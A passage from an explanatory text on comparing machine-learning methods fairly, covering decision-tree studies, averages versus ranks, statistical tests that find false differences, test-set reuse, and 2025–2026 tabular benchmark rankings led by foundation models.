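Tuning effort can also change the ranking. Erickson and colleagues tried up to 201 settings for each method. When they kept only the best setting, CatBoost came first. CatBoost is a program for gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones. When they combined the predictions of several settings, CatBoost fell to fourth and a neural network called TabM came first. The neural networks needed more computing time to match the tree-based methods, so a tight time limit would have favoured the trees.

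Van der Linden and colleagues based a checklist of six conditions on lessons from earlier studies of trees. The table shows how some of those studies did.

| Study | Same size limit for both | Greedy trees also unlimited | Small and large data sets | Trees deeper than three levels | Optimal trees tuned properly | Greedy trees tuned properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijssen and Fromont (2007) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
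| Bertsimas and Dunn (2017) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues (2020) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2021) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Marton and colleagues (2024) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Brita and colleagues (2025) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the 16 earlier comparisons on the full list meets all six conditions. Only Nijssen and Fromont, and Bertsimas and Dunn, compared the methods both with and without a shared size limit.

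The checklist should also include whether the solver finished. Bertsimas and Dunn meet five of the six conditions, but most of their "optimal" trees came from searches that ran out of time.

### When averages and ranks disagree

Suppose method A is more accurate than method B by 0.5 percentage points on eight data sets and less accurate by 5 points on two. A's average lead is

$$\frac{8\times 0.5 - 2\times 5}{10} = -0.6,$$

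so B has the higher average accuracy. But A ranks first on eight data sets and second on two, for an average rank of 1.2, while B's average rank is 1.8. Averages and ranks disagreed in the same way when van der Linden and colleagues measured balanced accuracy at depth five.

Someone with a single new problem like these ten will probably do better with A, but someone with many such problems, where every mistake matters equally, should prefer B. Finding out what the two exceptional data sets have in common would be even more useful.

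Oh (2026), in *Position*, proposes three checks for a method with the best average. Its average lead should be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of its lead across data sets. It should win on more than 60% of the data sets. It should also stay ahead no matter which 20% of them we remove. B passes the first check, with a ratio of 0.26, but wins on only 20% of the data sets and loses its lead if we remove the two on which it did best.

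Oh applied the three checks to pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards, as they stood at the end of 2025. On TabArena's three lists, between 58% and 61% of the comparisons failed at least one check. This means that first place often depends on a few data sets. It doesn't mean that most of the rankings are wrong, because the thresholds are conventions and a comparison had to fail only one check to be counted.

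Demšar recommended in 2006 that researchers compare methods by their average ranks. In the test that van der Linden and colleagues use, two average ranks differ significantly if the difference is larger than

$$q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where $k$ is the number of methods and $N$ the number of data sets. For two methods and a 5% chance of a false difference, $q$ is 1.96. With ten data sets the threshold is 0.62, so A's lead of 0.6 in average rank could be due to chance. With 109 data sets it would be 0.19. Ranks avoid the question of whether a percentage point means the same on an easy data set as on a hard one, but they also ignore how large B's two wins are.

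Each data set should count only once in such a test. Van der Linden and colleagues first average the ranks from each data set's five test folds, because the folds share training cases. Without this averaging, 109 data sets would count as 545 independent results.

### Tests that find false differences

Dietterich studied how often five statistical tests indicate a difference between two methods that are equally accurate. Two did so too often in some situations, and Dietterich advises against ever using them.

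One way to compare two methods is to divide the data repeatedly at random into training and test cases and apply a t-test to the differences in accuracy. With $r$ divisions, the test statistic is the average difference divided by $s/\sqrt r$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The formula assumes that the $r$ results are independent, but they all reuse the same cases. An analyst can therefore make a small chance difference look significant by adding more divisions.

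The other compares the two accuracies as if they came from separate test sets. When both models face the same cases, it is better to look only at the cases on which exactly one of them is right. Salzberg (1997), in *On Comparing Classifiers*, gives an example with 50 such cases, of which the first model gets 35 right and the second 15. McNemar's test computes

$$\frac{(|35-15|-1)^2}{50} = 7.2,$$

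which is above the 5% threshold of 3.84. If the split had been 30 to 20, the result would have been 1.6, and the models might well be equally accurate.

McNemar's test rarely detects a difference where none exists, but it uses a single training set. It can therefore show that one tree is better than another, but not that the same method would produce the better tree again from different training data. For methods quick enough to run ten times, Dietterich recommends a test that divides the data into halves, trains on each half and tests on the other, and repeats this five times. This assumes that the methods would rank the same if trained on all the data, which isn't always true.

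Running many tests can also produce significant results by chance. Salzberg describes a study that compared 14 variants of learning methods with a default method on 11 data sets, using a 5% threshold for each of the 154 comparisons. If there were no real differences, we would still expect about eight significant results. The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold for each comparison to about 0.03%.

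### When researchers reuse a test set

Choosing between methods by their test scores inflates the winner's score, as it did for the investment advisers. If 20 methods all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent mistakes, the highest of their scores on 1,000 test cases will average about 82.4%.

Van der Linden and colleagues describe a comparison of decision trees that may have favored one method. In 2022, Demirović and colleagues ran an exact solver with various depths and numbers of splits, ran CART with various depths, and reported the best test accuracy of each. Choosing the settings by test accuracy makes both results too optimistic. The solver had more settings to choose from, so its result may be inflated by more than CART's.

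The same thing can happen across a whole field without anyone intending it. Salzberg imagines 100 researchers who each compare the same two equally good methods. About five will find a significant difference by chance and publish it, while the others move on. Exposing the error requires repeating the experiment on new data, because a new division of the same data set into training and test cases isn't enough.

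Salzberg also argues that every adjustment to a method during tuning should count as a separate experiment. A 1996 survey by Flexer found that only three of 43 neural network studies in leading journals had used separate data for tuning.

### How rankings on tabular data have changed

In 2022, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux published a paper on why tree-based models still outperformed deep learning (large neural networks) on typical tabular data. By 2025, this was no longer generally true. TabM, a neural network, led the TabArena benchmark when Erickson and colleagues combined several settings of each method, and TabPFNv2, a tabular foundation model, led on the 33 smaller data sets.

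A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a large number of data sets, many of them artificial. For a new problem, the analyst gives it the training cases and the new cases, and it predicts the outcomes of the new cases without further training.

Foundation models now lead the whole benchmark. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, list 99 methods as they stood in October 2026. The list uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A method that is $\Delta$ points ahead of another has a predicted chance of

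$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

of doing better on a given data set. The last column shows how much of a method's error the best method on each data set would remove, on average.

| Method | Kind | Elo rating | Average rank | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 6.2 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 | Foundation model | 1,948 | 6.5 | 3.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,859 | 9.2 | 7.6% |
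| RealMLP, tuned and combined | Neural network | 1,476 | 32.5 | 15.1% |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 38.7 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost, tuned and combined | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 39.7 | 16.7% |
| Random forest, default settings | Averaged trees | 1,000 | 79.2 | 28.0% |

LightGBM, the highest-rated tree-based method, ranks 25th. Kumo-Tabular has a predicted 96% chance of beating LightGBM on a given data set, but only a 51% chance of beating LimiX-2. LimiX-2 has a smaller gap to the best method than Kumo-Tabular does, so which of the two is better depends on the measure.

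Rankings also go out of date quickly. In May 2026, *TabPFN-3* (2026) reported that its model had a higher rating than the earlier foundation models in the comparison. By October the model was in 12th place. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), from September, also considers computing time. At every time budget, one of three versions of TabPFN-3.5 had the highest rating among the methods compared. Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2 have since overtaken the standard version on accuracy.

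These results are for data in which new cases resemble the old ones. Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, tested 11 methods on 142 data sets, many of which don't fit that description. In some, the test cases come from a later period than the training cases, and in others they come from groups, such as hospitals, that don't appear in the training data. The foundation models available in June did best on small data sets, but tuned older methods were still ahead on grouped data and on data sets with more than 100,000 training cases.

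The right test depends on how people will use the model. An investigator looking for fraud among past payments can hold out payments at random. A bank that wants to stop fraud in new payments should test on payments made after those in the training data. Purucker and colleagues found that, on two data sets with grouped records, ignoring the groups when dividing the data drastically changed the ranking of methods.

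In Cheng and colleagues' October results for the same 142 data sets, the ten highest-ranked models are all newer foundation models, but this overall ranking doesn't show whether they also lead on large or grouped data. Their advantage is also smaller than on TabArena. Causilo, another foundation model, has a predicted 89% chance of beating LightGBM on a TabArena data set, but a 74% chance on one from the newer benchmark. The newer benchmark contains kinds of data that suit foundation models less well, which could explain the difference. Developers may also have adapted their models to TabArena, whose data sets and scores are public, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

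Foundation models also have an inductive bias, which comes partly from the artificial data sets used to train them. Cheng and colleagues generated these data sets differently but kept the design of an existing network. Its TabArena rating for predicting numbers rose from 1,688 to 1,916, while its rating for predicting classes rose by only 12 points. They also discard artificial data sets that show too little connection between features and outcomes, but warn that this may make the model worse on noisy real data.

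None of the 99 methods on the October list is a single decision tree, so the list is little help to someone who needs a small tree.

### Rewriting a claim

"Optimal trees predict better than greedy trees" is too broad. It leaves out the kind of data, the size limit, the tuning and the measure, and it is false for some choices of each. The study by van der Linden and colleagues supports a narrower version:

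On 109 public data sets with two classes, at most 50 features and at most 100,000 cases, optimal trees had a higher average test accuracy than CART trees with the same depth limit and the same yes/no features, by 1.3 percentage points at depth three and 1.7 at depth five. The size of both kinds of tree was tuned by cross-validation. Without a depth limit, CART was slightly more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were about five times as large.
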